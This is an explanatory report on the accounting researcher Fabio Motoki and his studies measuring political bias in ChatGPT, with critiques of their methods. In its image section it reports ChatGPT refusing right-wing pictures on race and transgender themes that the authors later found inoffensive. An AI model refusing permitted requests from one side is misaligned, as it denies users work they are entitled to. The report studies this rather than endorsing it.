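# Fabio Motoki: career and research on political bias in language models

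## From computer engineering to accounting research and chatbots

Fabio Motoki is an accounting researcher who works on company disclosure, the quality of reported earnings and, since 2023, the political leanings of AI chatbots. His public profile comes from the chatbot research. In August 2023, when he was a lecturer at the University of East Anglia in Norwich, England, he and two coauthors in Brazil published *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), a study of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. It reported that ChatGPT leaned systematically toward the Democrats in the United States, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. By Motoki's count, the media have featured the paper more than 150 times, including in The Washington Post, Forbes and The Telegraph. A follow-up, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*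 (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), compared a newer version of ChatGPT with Americans who had answered the same survey questions, and also tested the chatbot's essays and pictures.

Motoki's doctorate is in accounting and management, and most of his published work is about companies, investors and entrepreneurs.

### Company jobs and university posts

Motoki has a degree in computer engineering, and most of the company jobs he lists involved systems and data. He was a systems analyst at Chocolates Garoto, a Brazilian chocolate maker owned by Nestlé. For the drug company Novartis, he analysed how effective its sales representatives were in Central America and the Caribbean. At PayWithMyBank, a payments company that Trustly later bought, he was a data analyst and led fraud management. He also worked as an investment analyst at Alphamar Investimentos in Brazil.

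During his PhD he was a visiting scholar at two American business schools, the Walton College at the University of Arkansas and the Krannert School at Purdue University. After graduating he took a postdoctoral post at the Federal University of Espírito Santo, in southeastern Brazil. He was also an associate professor at FUCAPE Business School, in the same state. In Britain he was an assistant professor at the University of East Anglia's Norwich Business School and an adjunct lecturer at Cambridge's Judge Business School. He is now an assistant professor of accounting at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley.

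Motoki's biography gives no dates for these posts, but the two ChatGPT papers show roughly when he worked in Norwich. He gave a Norwich address on the manuscript that *Public Choice* received in March 2023 and on the follow-up, which was published in February 2025. By July 2026 he had moved to Texas, so the many news reports that place him at East Anglia refer to a former post.

Motoki is an associate editor of the *Review of Business Management* and a former editor-in-chief of *Brazilian Business Review*, both Brazilian journals. He is also an investor in the start-up Freatz / Almoço Grátis and a co-founder of two others, NossoBB, where he is a board member, and Upthinkr, where he is a consultant. He has held the consultant role since August 2019, according to the record in the University of East Anglia's *Upthinkr Venture Knowledge*. In 2019 he and two coauthors also published a comparison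 of why Brazilian and foreign founders open technology companies.

The other work Motoki lists from before 2023 includes papers on family-managed firms, Brazilian mutual funds, bitcoin prices on Brazilian exchanges, and the adoption of international accounting standards by small companies. One paper from 2019 is fairly close to his later work because it measured slant in language. It analysed the tone of conference calls, the telephone meetings in which a company's managers discuss results with investors.

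### Executive pay and the fear of kidnapping

The best example of Motoki's research before he turned to AI is a 2016 study of Brazilian companies that would not publish what they paid their executives. It is probably the core of his doctorate, because he says his main dissertation paper appeared in the *Journal of Business Finance & Accounting*, and this is the only one of his two articles there that predates his ChatGPT work.

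In December 2009, a new rule from the CVM, Brazil's securities regulator, began requiring listed companies to disclose executive pay in much more detail. Ibef, an association of finance executives, challenged the rule in court. It argued that the rule conflicted with Brazilian company law, invaded executives' privacy and put their safety at risk, according to *Publicly held companies must disclose individual remuneration of officers and directors*, a note on the case by the law firm Machado Meyer. Ibef won an injunction that allowed companies to withhold the figures.

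They feared kidnapping. Bloomberg's *Brazilian CEO kidnappings fuel fight to keep pay secret* (2014) recounted how companies cited the kidnapping of the businessman Abilio Diniz, who had been held for several days. More than a third of Brazil's most-traded companies were then refusing to comply, among them the aircraft maker Embraer, the bank Itaú Unibanco and the mining company Vale. Shareholders disliked the secrecy because, without the figures, they could not tell whether executives were overpaying themselves.

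Disclosure rules normally leave researchers little to compare, because every company has to obey them. Here companies could lawfully refuse, and only some did, which gave researchers a rare chance to study how the two groups differed. In *Non-compliance in Executive Compensation Disclosure*, Costa, Galdi and colleagues (2016), a team of four that included Motoki, examined why companies refused and what the consequences were. Companies don't report how afraid their executives are, so the team used the level of crime in the state where each company had its headquarters as a proxy for that fear. They controlled for firm characteristics and measures of social and economic inequality.

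Companies were more likely to refuse full disclosure if they were in more violent states or paid their chief executives more. Those that refused also tended to have a wider bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which traders will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it. Traders tend to widen that gap when they suspect that someone else knows more than they do. Costa and colleagues took the wider spread as a sign that investors distrusted the refusal.

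The crime result is open to dispute because Barros, Silveira and colleagues (2015) studied the same episode in *Facing the Regulators* and found no such role for state crime rates. They thought a more likely motive was conflicts of interest between the people who run a company and its other shareholders. The companies that withheld the figures tended to be larger, with weaker corporate governance and more concentrated ownership.

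A state crime rate is a crude measure because it assigns every company in a state the same number regardless of its executives' actual exposure, so the result can easily depend on the choice of control variables. The pay result is also ambiguous, since a very well paid chief executive is a better target for kidnappers but also has more to hide from shareholders. The spread may reflect wariness that investors already felt toward closely held, poorly governed companies before any of them invoked the injunction.

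The legal dispute ended in 2018, when a federal appeals court voted 3–0 to revoke the injunction. Companies had until June 25 to publish.

### Why a single chat is weak evidence

Like fear of kidnapping, a chatbot's political lean has to be inferred from other evidence. Understanding why Motoki chose his method requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces an answer.

A language model is a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a user's text, called a prompt. ChatGPT is built on such models, and the underlying model changes over time. The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5, and the 2025 study tested GPT-4. A political lean can enter a model through the training text or through fine-tuning, a later round of training in which the developer steers the model toward some kinds of answers and away from others.

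The model writes its reply to a prompt one word, or piece of a word, at a time, rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step, it computes a probability for each word or piece that might come next, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

Suppose a prompt asks whether taxes on the rich should rise and permits only "agree" or "disagree", and the model gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent. The model will then answer "disagree" in four chats out of ten. A screenshot of one of those four accurately shows that chat but is very little evidence of how the model answers overall.

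A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves the 60–40 split unchanged. At 0.5 the split becomes about 69–31, and at 2 about 55–45. Close to zero, the model picks the more likely word almost every time, although Motoki and colleagues point out that some variation remains even at the minimum setting.

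Asking the same question many times and averaging the answers solves this problem. In the example above, the share of "agree" would usually fall between 50 and 70 percent over 100 chats, and between 53 and 67 percent over 200. In the 2025 study, Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question 200 times for each role they had it play, and tracked the running average. On equal rights and religious policy, the average hardly moved from the first answer. On offensive speech and trade, the answers varied so much between rounds that the average could swing from the right to the left before it settled, generally after about 100 rounds. Someone who asked such a question only once could have got the wrong impression in either direction.

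Repetition removes only the effect of chance. If the wording of a question nudges the model toward one answer, that effect will remain after 200 repetitions. The order of the questions can also matter, because the model's input includes the earlier questions and answers, so Motoki and his coauthors shuffled the order in every round.

### How the AI work began

Motoki told Dolan (2025), in the article *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias* on the news site PsyPost, that the project began as "a conversation between friends" who were impressed by how well the first ChatGPT could hold a conversation and summarise a text. People were already accusing it of political bias, usually on the basis of one exchange. Motoki and his friends knew that ChatGPT's answers were partly random, so they did not find this very solid evidence and started working out how to measure political bias properly.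 In the 2025 paper, the three coauthors thank Matthew Agarwala for inspiring them to take up the project.

*Public Choice* received the manuscript on March 17, 2023, less than four months after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, and accepted it on July 21. The researchers gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire 100 times and compared its ordinary answers with those it gave when told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican.

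The questionnaire method appealed partly because outsiders could use it. Some earlier methods needed access to the numerical representations of words inside a model, or a purpose-built program to classify its output, and a questionnaire needs neither. Motoki and colleagues also noted that the common measures often contradicted each other. Motoki, who has a degree in computer engineering, told Dolan that he wanted to enable society to oversee AI tools, and that the team brought a social-science perspective to a debate dominated by computer science.

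Valdemar Pinho Neto, the second author of both studies, is an economist at FGV EPGE, the graduate school of economics of the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. The third author appears as Victor Rodrigues, of Nova Educação in Fortaleza, on the 2023 paper and as Victor Rangel, of the São Paulo business school Insper, on the 2025 paper. They are the same person. His e-mail address on the first paper contains both surnames, and Motoki lists the second paper under "Rodrigues". The three state in the first paper that they contributed equally. CAPES, the Brazilian government agency that supports graduate education, partly funded both studies.

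In the 2025 paper, Motoki declares that OpenAI paid him less than $10,000 in September 2023 for red teaming GPT-4 with Vision, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. Red teaming means trying to provoke a system into faulty or harmful output so that its maker can find the weak points. Pinho Neto and Rangel declare no financial interests related to the research.

The declaration matters because the 2025 study examines OpenAI's products and also used one of them, GPT-4 with Vision, to help judge the pictures. A payment from OpenAI would be more troubling if Motoki had cleared ChatGPT of bias, but he reported a left-wing lean in print the month before the payment, and he and his coauthors reported one again afterwards.

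## Asking ChatGPT political questionnaires

In their 2023 study, Motoki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's default answers, which it gave without taking anyone's point of view, with its answers as a supporter of each party. They counted it as political bias if the default answers were much closer to its answers as one party's supporter than to its answers as the other's.

### The Political Compass test

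The researchers used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The statements cover subjects such as taxes, schooling, religion and sex. Each has four possible responses, with no neutral option, which the researchers scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree".

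A single prompt contained all the statements and asked for three answers to each: the model's own choice, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's. The researchers averaged the answers from the 100 shuffled rounds by bootstrapping. They drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, took their mean, and did this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 means shows how precise the average is. Bootstrapping made little difference to the result, because the rest of the analysis used only the averages, which are almost the same as the plain means of the original answers.

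The second statement on the questionnaire is "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The default answer averaged 1.42, about halfway between disagreeing and agreeing. That was almost identical to the Democrat's average of 1.43 and about one point below the Republican's 2.41.

To combine all 62 statements, the researchers fitted a straight line for each persona:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer + error

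The slope, β₁, is how much the default score tends to rise when the persona's score is one point higher. The intercept, β₀, is the predicted default score when the persona strongly disagrees with a statement. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It ranges from 1, when the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, to −1, when one always rises as the other falls. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the default answers and divided by the spread of the persona's answers, so it can change even when the correlation does not.

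| Persona | Correlation with default | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average Republican | −0.12 | −0.19 | 1.68 |
| Radical Republican | −0.86 | −0.92 | 2.79 |

The correlation with the average Republican was too weak to distinguish from zero. ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a Lula supporter in the Brazilian version of the test, and 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter in the British version. The correlations with a Jair Bolsonaro supporter and a Conservative Party supporter were more clearly negative than the correlation with the average Republican.

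### Moving together and matching

A high correlation shows that two sets of answers move together, but the answers themselves can still differ. If the default had scored one point above the Democrat on every statement, the correlation would have been 1 even though the two never gave the same answer. When the researchers repeated the test on a scale from 0 to 10, the overall pattern held, but the default and the Democrat differed on the statement about supporting one's country. The default averaged 4.33, the Democrat 7.00 and the Republican 8.25.

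Motoki and colleagues used the intercept to measure the distance between the answers, interpreting it as "average disagreement", which in general it is not. If the default score were always half the persona's, the intercept would be zero, which they would read as perfect agreement. By the same reading, the radical Republican's intercept of 2.79 would mean near-total disagreement on a scale that ends at 3. But where that persona scores 2, the line predicts a default score of 0.96, a gap of only about one point.

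The simplest way to measure the distance is to subtract one average from the other for each statement. On the original scale, ChatGPT's default is 0.18 points from the average Democrat and 0.65 from the average Republican, and it is closer to the Democrat on 58 of the 62 statements. These figures were calculated for this report from the study's published averages. They support the study's conclusion better than the intercept does, but only if the model's answers accurately reflected how Democrats and Republicans would respond.

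### How well the model played its parts

In one of several checks on the impersonations, the researchers asked for radical versions of each persona. The correlation with the Republican fell from −0.12 to −0.86, as expected if the model distinguished the radical version from the ordinary one. The slope for the radical Democrat was also lower, mainly because the radical's answers were more spread out. The researchers took this as a sign of weaker agreement, but the correlation barely changed.

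Individual answers were less convincing. When ChatGPT impersonated a radical Republican, it was less willing to support the country right or wrong than when it impersonated an average one (2.07 against 2.41). It also had the average Democrat agree more than the average Republican that the rich are too highly taxed (1.50 against 1.06), which is the wrong way round.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write politically neutral questions, to check that the word "Democrat" was not producing agreement by itself. Both personas' answers to these questions correlated strongly with its default answers. This was an easy test to pass, because many of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether people prefer a comfortable bed to a hard floor.

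In the last check, ChatGPT answered as members of different professions. Its answers as an economist, professor or government employee resembled its answers as a Democrat, in line with surveys of those groups. Its answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to those it gave as a Republican, and its answers as a member of the military were closer to those it gave as a Democrat, although the real military leans Republican. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It is also evidence that the model was bad at impersonation, which is a problem for the main test because that test uses the impersonated answers as its standard of comparison.

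Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* that a model that is bad at playing a persona can appear biased even when its ordinary answers are not. He also pointed out that many politicised questions have a correct answer, so a model may agree with one party on some of them because that party is right.

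### Objections to the model and the prompt

The best-known critique, AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, appeared within days of the study's publication. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, rather than ChatGPT.

The paper's online appendix explains why the researchers used text-davinci-003 in place of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not fully disclose ChatGPT's settings, but it said the chatbot came from the GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. The researchers set the temperature at 0.7 because OpenAI's sample code used that value and ChatGPT gave the same figure when asked. But a chatbot is a poor source on its own settings. When they asked ChatGPT whether it used text-davinci-003, it answered no, and in two consecutive replies it gave its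 size as 774 million and then 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model they chose was a reasonable substitute for ChatGPT, but the paper's title and main text present the results as ChatGPT's own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the prompt forced the model to choose. They put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, and GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 of them and GPT-3.5 on 33. They counted an answer as a refusal if it reported only someone else's view, such as that of economists. When they offered multiple-choice options, both versions answered directly about 80 percent of the time. With the study's prompt, which required an answer in a fixed format without explanation, text-davinci-003 never refused. They guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to follow formatting instructions closely because other programs often depend on the output.

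The refusals show that the study relied on answers ChatGPT users would often not have received if they had simply asked for an opinion, but they do not show that ChatGPT was neutral. AI Snake Oil called the paper only weak evidence for a liberal bias that might well exist. The technology site TechSpot went further, adding "Correction: it doesn't" to the headline of midian182's *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses* on August 20, three days after the study came out.

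Colin Fraser found a more serious problem when he ran the study's prompt in ChatGPT itself, according to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. The chatbot agreed more often with the Democrat, as in the study, only when the prompt named the Democrat first, and it favored the Republican when the order was reversed. Overall, it agreed with the party named first 81 percent of the time.

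Shuffling the statements does not fix this. Each line of the reply gave the statement, the model's own choice, the Democrat's choice and the Republican's choice, in that order. Shuffling moves whole lines, so the Democrat still comes before the Republican on every line in all 100 rounds. One possible cause is that the model writes its own choice immediately before the first party's and tends to repeat what it has just written. The neutral questions could not have revealed the problem, because the two personas give much the same answers to them. The researchers needed to alternate the order of the parties or ask about each in a separate prompt, but the paper describes neither.

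Fraser's result weakens the comparison between the parties more than the default answers. Some of those answers look liberal on their own. On average, the model disagreed that abortion should always be illegal when the woman's life is not in danger (0.63) and that the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes (0.77). It agreed that same-sex couples should be able to adopt (1.95). But even these answers came from a prompt that mentioned both parties, and the study had no survey of real people to help judge how unusual they were.

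Other researchers had already used a cleaner design for Brookings' *The politics of AI*. They tested ChatGPT itself in April 2023, starting a new chat for each assertion. They also presented the opposite of every assertion and found that the order of the pair made no difference. Like Motoki and colleagues, however, they allowed no explanations. ChatGPT could answer only "Support" or "Not support".

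The three authors do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to Narayanan and Kapoor or to Fraser. VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers That Claim ChatGPT Has Left Political* reported that Rangel discussed criticism in general terms with the news site Cointelegraph. He acknowledged arguments that the questions might be leading or that the results might reflect randomness, and said the team had run checks to address alternative explanations. The authors also stressed that the paper did not settle the subject.

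### Whether questionnaires suit chatbots

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the Political Compass, the questionnaire used in the study, is a popular quiz rather than a validated research tool. Motoki and colleagues had already argued that they did not need the quiz to place anyone accurately on its axes, because they compared answers to the same statement and needed only statements on which political beliefs affect the answer. This is a fair defence of the comparison, although different statements could still produce a different correlation.

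They also repeated the test with a second quiz, the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRLabs, and got similar results. This quiz is hardly more rigorous than the first. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the same site offers a test that tells users which Greek god they most resemble.

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models and found that ten of them forced the model to pick an option. They then gave the quiz to ten models without forcing a choice. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. In a sample of 100 such non-answers from all ten models, 95 said the model could not hold an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only six were outright refusals. Under stronger prompts, including one warning that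 the user would lose their job, GPT-3.5 mostly picked an option, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements when given ten versions of the opening question that meant the same thing. For example, it disagreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "view" but agreed when asked for its "thoughts". Changing the wording moved GPT-3.5 on the quiz's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but it stayed on the libertarian left with all ten wordings.

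This may be why researchers continue to use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites researcher David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. But agreement between questionnaires does not show how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) suggested in an October talk that a chatbot's political bias may not exist independently of its users, because it depends on what they ask. They wanted AI companies to publish reports on how people actually use their chatbots.

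Some later studies have tried to test models in ways closer to normal use. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the replies. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

The format of the prompt still makes a large difference. In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test of several chatbots in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in about 80 percent of its replies. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun that got similar results with the Post's instructions. The share fell to 62 percent without the 30-word limit on replies, which leaves little room for a second side, and to 34 percent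 without any of the Post's standing instructions.

### The comparison with surveyed Americans

For their 2025 study, Motoki and colleagues used real people's survey answers instead of the model's portrayal of partisans. They used the Political Typology Quiz from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation that had put the same questions to a nationally representative panel of Americans in 2021. Respondents had also rated how warmly they felt about Biden and Trump from 0 to 100. The researchers classed people as left-wing if they gave Biden at least 70 and Trump no more than 15, and as right-wing if they did the reverse.

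GPT-4 answered as an average American, a left-wing American and a right-wing American. Each persona had its own prompt, so the order of parties could not distort the result. The researchers also used 200 rounds and running averages, which addressed what they called a shortcoming of the 2023 study, the lack of a check that its averages had stabilized.

Some problems remained, since GPT-4 still had to choose from fixed options and received a list of questions in one prompt. The test also no longer measured default answers. Motoki and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that its choices would not count as ChatGPT's own opinions, and they mainly compared its portrayal of an average American with the real average. They call a gap between the two value misalignment. A model could portray Americans inaccurately and still give balanced answers of its own, or the reverse.

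The researchers used 19 questions and put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When they plotted GPT-4's average American against real left-wing Americans, the slope was 0.752, compared with 0.447 for the real average American. Both slopes against right-wing Americans were close to zero, at 0.056 for GPT-4 and 0.051 for the real average. Motoki and colleagues concluded that the public was already closer to the left than to the right on these questions, and that GPT-4 exaggerated that leaning.

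With 19 questions, the difference between 0.752 and 0.447 is not very certain. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each slope, are 0.164 and 0.070. By our own rough calculation, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors if the slopes were independent, slightly short of the two that researchers usually look for. The slopes are not independent, because they use the same questions and the same left-wing answers, and a test that accounted for this could give a stronger or weaker result.

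The slope is steeper for GPT-4's average American than for the real one because GPT-4's answers are more spread out. Their correlation with left-wing answers, calculated from the paper's regression results, is lower, at 0.73 against 0.80. The steeper slope therefore also need not mean that GPT-4 portrayed Americans as further left than they are.

GPT-4 could have produced that spread by giving more extreme answers than the population's average. Suppose 60 percent of Americans choose the option scored 1 and the rest choose the option scored 0. The survey average is 0.6, but a model that always picks the more popular option averages 1. If every survey average moved away from the midpoint of the scale by a factor of 1.7, the slope against left-wing Americans would rise from 0.447 to 0.76, and the slope against right-wing Americans would be 0.09. Both are close to GPT-4's results. This calculation,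 which is also not in the paper, does not rule out a left-wing lean, but it shows that the slopes alone are not enough to distinguish a left-wing lean from a tendency to exaggerate majority opinion.

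## Testing the text and images ChatGPT produces

In the 2025 study, Motoki and colleagues also tested short essays and pictures that ChatGPT produced on the same subjects as the Pew questions. They were responding to Röttger and colleagues, who had objected to quiz-based studies because people mostly ask chatbots to write things and few ever give one a questionnaire. Motoki and colleagues also pointed out that news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters were adopting generative AI, so a political lean in its writing could reach people who had never used a chatbot.

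### Essays on 19 themes

GPT-4 first reduced each Pew question to a theme of no more than five words, such as "US military supremacy". For each of the 19 themes, it then wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from a "general perspective", 20 from a "left-wing perspective" and 20 from a "right-wing perspective", or 1,140 essays in all.

The researchers compared the essays using a separate language model, RoBERTa, in a version trained to judge whether the meaning of one text follows from another. Two essays could therefore score as similar even if they used different words. For each theme, the researchers paired each of the 20 general essays with each of the 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing ones, which gave 400 comparisons per side. The side with the higher average score was closer to GPT-4's general writing.

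The general essays were closer to the left on 13 themes, closer to the right on four and tied on two. They were closer to the left by the widest margin on the size of government and offensive speech, and to the right on military supremacy and whether the United States is superior to other countries. The researchers also looked at which words the general essays shared with only one side. On government, the essays emphasised the environment and access to health care more than defence or entrepreneurship.

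On four themes, including trade and corporate profits, the average scores differed by only 0.01 or less, and a statistical test found no significant difference. The test treats the 800 comparisons on each theme as independent, although they come from only 60 essays, so some of the other 15 differences may be less certain than they look.

The titles may have affected the results too. The prompt called for arguments defending a point of view, so an opinion essay called "Transgender acceptance in society" will probably favor acceptance, and one called "US military supremacy" may well favor supremacy. If so, part of the variation between themes comes from the titles rather than from GPT-4's political leaning. Reversing the titles would have tested this, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

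A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the left-wing and right-wing essays itself. Motoki and colleagues borrowed the idea for the test from an index of newspaper slant by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who compared newspapers with phrases that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress. Motoki's test had no such outside standard. If GPT-4's left-wing essays were one step from the political centre and its right-wing essays were two steps away, an essay at the centre would be closer to the left-wing ones.

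Even if the left-wing and right-wing essays were accurate, comparing against them would not establish whether ChatGPT is biased. The Pew survey had shown that the American public was closer to the left on these questions, so essays that accurately reflected typical opinion would probably lean left too. The study has no estimate of how many of the 19 themes an unbiased model would put on each side.

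### One picture for each perspective

For the image test, ChatGPT wrote a description of each picture and passed it to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. In January and February 2024, the researchers collected one general, one left-wing and one right-wing picture for each theme. They asked GPT-4 with Vision (GPT-4V) how similar the general picture's message was to each of the other two, from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored the written descriptions in the same way. Gemini did not score the pictures because at the time it refused to analyse any that contained people.

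The table shows how similar each judge found the left-wing and right-wing versions to the general one. The last column is the average left-wing score minus the average right-wing score.

| Judge | Material scored | Size of government (left / right) | Military supremacy (left / right) | Average gap, 19 themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Pictures | 75% / 30% | 20% / 85% | 23.9 points |
| GPT-4 | Descriptions | 85% / 20% | 40% / 70% | 26.6 points |
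| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Descriptions | 80% / 20% | 70% / 50% | 25.5 points |

The average gaps are four to six times their standard errors, so chance differences between pictures are unlikely to explain them. The results for individual themes are much weaker because each theme has only one picture per side. Motoki's research on chatbots began with the observation that a single answer is weak evidence, and the same applies to a single picture. A second set could easily have reversed some of the rankings.

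The agreement between the judges shows that they interpreted the same material in much the same way, but not that ChatGPT would usually produce such material. GPT-4V and GPT-4 always ranked the two sides in the same order, but both come from OpenAI, which also made the image generator and for which Motoki had done paid testing of GPT-4V. Gemini, from a competitor, disagreed with them on three themes. The researchers described some of the pictures themselves but did not have a panel of people score them.

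The order of the pictures might also matter, as the order of the parties did when Fraser tried the 2023 prompt. The paper lists the left-wing picture before the right-wing one and does not mention swapping them. But order cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-4V put the right-wing picture far ahead on military supremacy.

It is also hard to know what the scores measure. The general and left-wing pictures about the size of government were colourful and showed a government in harmony with its people. The right-wing picture was black and white and suggested an oppressive government that kept people poor. The prompt asked about the pictures' messages, but colour and mood may have influenced the scores. The test could not show whether right-wing Americans would recognise their own view of government in that picture.

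### The pictures ChatGPT refused to make

ChatGPT refused to produce right-wing pictures about racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities, and the acceptance of transgender people. It refused no left-wing pictures. When the researchers asked why, it replied that such a picture could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias".

For these themes, the scores in the table come from pictures with a "moderate right-wing perspective". This substitution probably narrowed the overall gap, because a moderate picture should be closer to the general one. The authors later obtained right-wing pictures on all three themes and found nothing offensive in them.

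The refusals are easier to interpret than the similarity scores because recognising a refusal doesn't require an AI judge. They show that ChatGPT treated similar requests from the two sides differently. But the researchers do not report how many times they made each request, and all three refusals concerned race or gender identity, where a developer's safeguards against hateful content are likely to be strictest. A safeguard that reacts to "right-wing" in a request about race would produce this pattern even if OpenAI never meant to block conservative opinions.

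Motoki and colleagues compared the refusals to Google's problems with Gemini's image generator in early 2024. They considered ChatGPT's behavior potentially more dangerous because it was harder to detect.

### Motoki's policy views and free-speech law

In a press release from the University of East Anglia, Motoki said that the output of popular AI systems should be as impartial as possible. He does not present his findings as a case for making chatbots more conservative. "If it were biased to the right, we should be equally concerned," he said of the 2023 results, in The College Fix's *ChatGPT has 'systematic political bias' towards the left*.

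The 2025 paper calls for greater transparency and accountability from developers and regulators, but gives few details. It says that labelling text as AI-generated would not be enough, citing an experiment in which labelled AI text influenced people as much as human text did. Publishing the results of bias tests would fit the paper's argument better.

Their legal argument is weaker. They present the refusals as evidence in the debate over how the First Amendment to the US Constitution applies to AI. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech. It does not require a private company to produce or carry any particular opinion, so OpenAI did not violate it by refusing to make a picture.

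Motoki and colleagues recognise that OpenAI blocked the pictures, not a law, but they quote the Supreme Court's 1945 opinion in *Associated Press v. United States*, which they take as some precedent for applying the First Amendment to private organisations. The news agency's rules let its members keep out their competitors, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not exempt the agency from the antitrust laws. Congress can therefore regulate some private restraints on publishing, but the amendment does not itself prohibit them.

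The paper also suggests that one-sided refusals may fall under the fairness doctrine of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator. The doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and include opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce and the government decided who could use them. It did not cover newspapers, and a chatbot does not need a broadcast licence. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987 and removed it from its rules in 2011, so it could not apply to ChatGPT when the paper came out in 2025.

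The doctrine can still serve as an analogy. Motoki and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 60 percent of the market for AI tools, and someone could argue that such a dominant product should have to treat both sides fairly. But a new law requiring this might violate the First Amendment. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. Developers could make the same objection if courts treated their decisions about a chatbot's output as speech.

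Any such law would also need a definition of bias. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the Stanford study of perceived slant, notes that the Trump administration was trying to make AI "free from ideological bias" but had not explained how to measure such bias or how to keep the effort from becoming government censorship.

### The average American or equal approval

The 2025 study uses the average American as the standard for ChatGPT's values. An advantage of this standard is that researchers can measure it with a survey. But the average is itself a position, and it can be far from what many people think. If 60 percent of Americans support a policy and 40 percent oppose it, a chatbot that matches the average leans toward support. On questions where the public is closer to the left, a chatbot could meet this standard and still give conservatives little sign that it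 understood their view.

Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, would show an answer on a controversial topic to people on each side and ask whether it fairly included their perspective. Among answers that both sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. If 80 percent of left-wing readers and 40 percent of right-wing readers approved of one answer, while 65 percent of both groups approved of another, Stray would choose the second.

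The standard is less demanding than it may sound, because readers only have to find their own view fairly represented, not agree with the answer. Stray compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

He considered and rejected the simpler rule that a chatbot should never change anyone's political views. A model trained to follow it would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts from people who might find them convincing. He discussed an experiment in which conversations with language models moved voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He didn't think this alone showed bias, because the models could have persuaded people with good arguments or by leaving things out. The same distinction applies to Motoki's concern that a biased chatbot could influence elections, since a left-leaning answer can persuade people without doing so unfairly.

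Stray's standard has practical problems. Someone has to decide which groups count as sides, and testing many answers would require many surveys. A group might also withhold approval from any answer that contradicted its factual beliefs, which could pressure developers to soften accurate statements.

The Stanford study comes closer to Stray's idea than Motoki's AI judges do because it used American raters, but it asked them about slant, not fair representation. The raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans. This suggests developers can change at least part of the lean without retraining the model.

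### Tests of newer models

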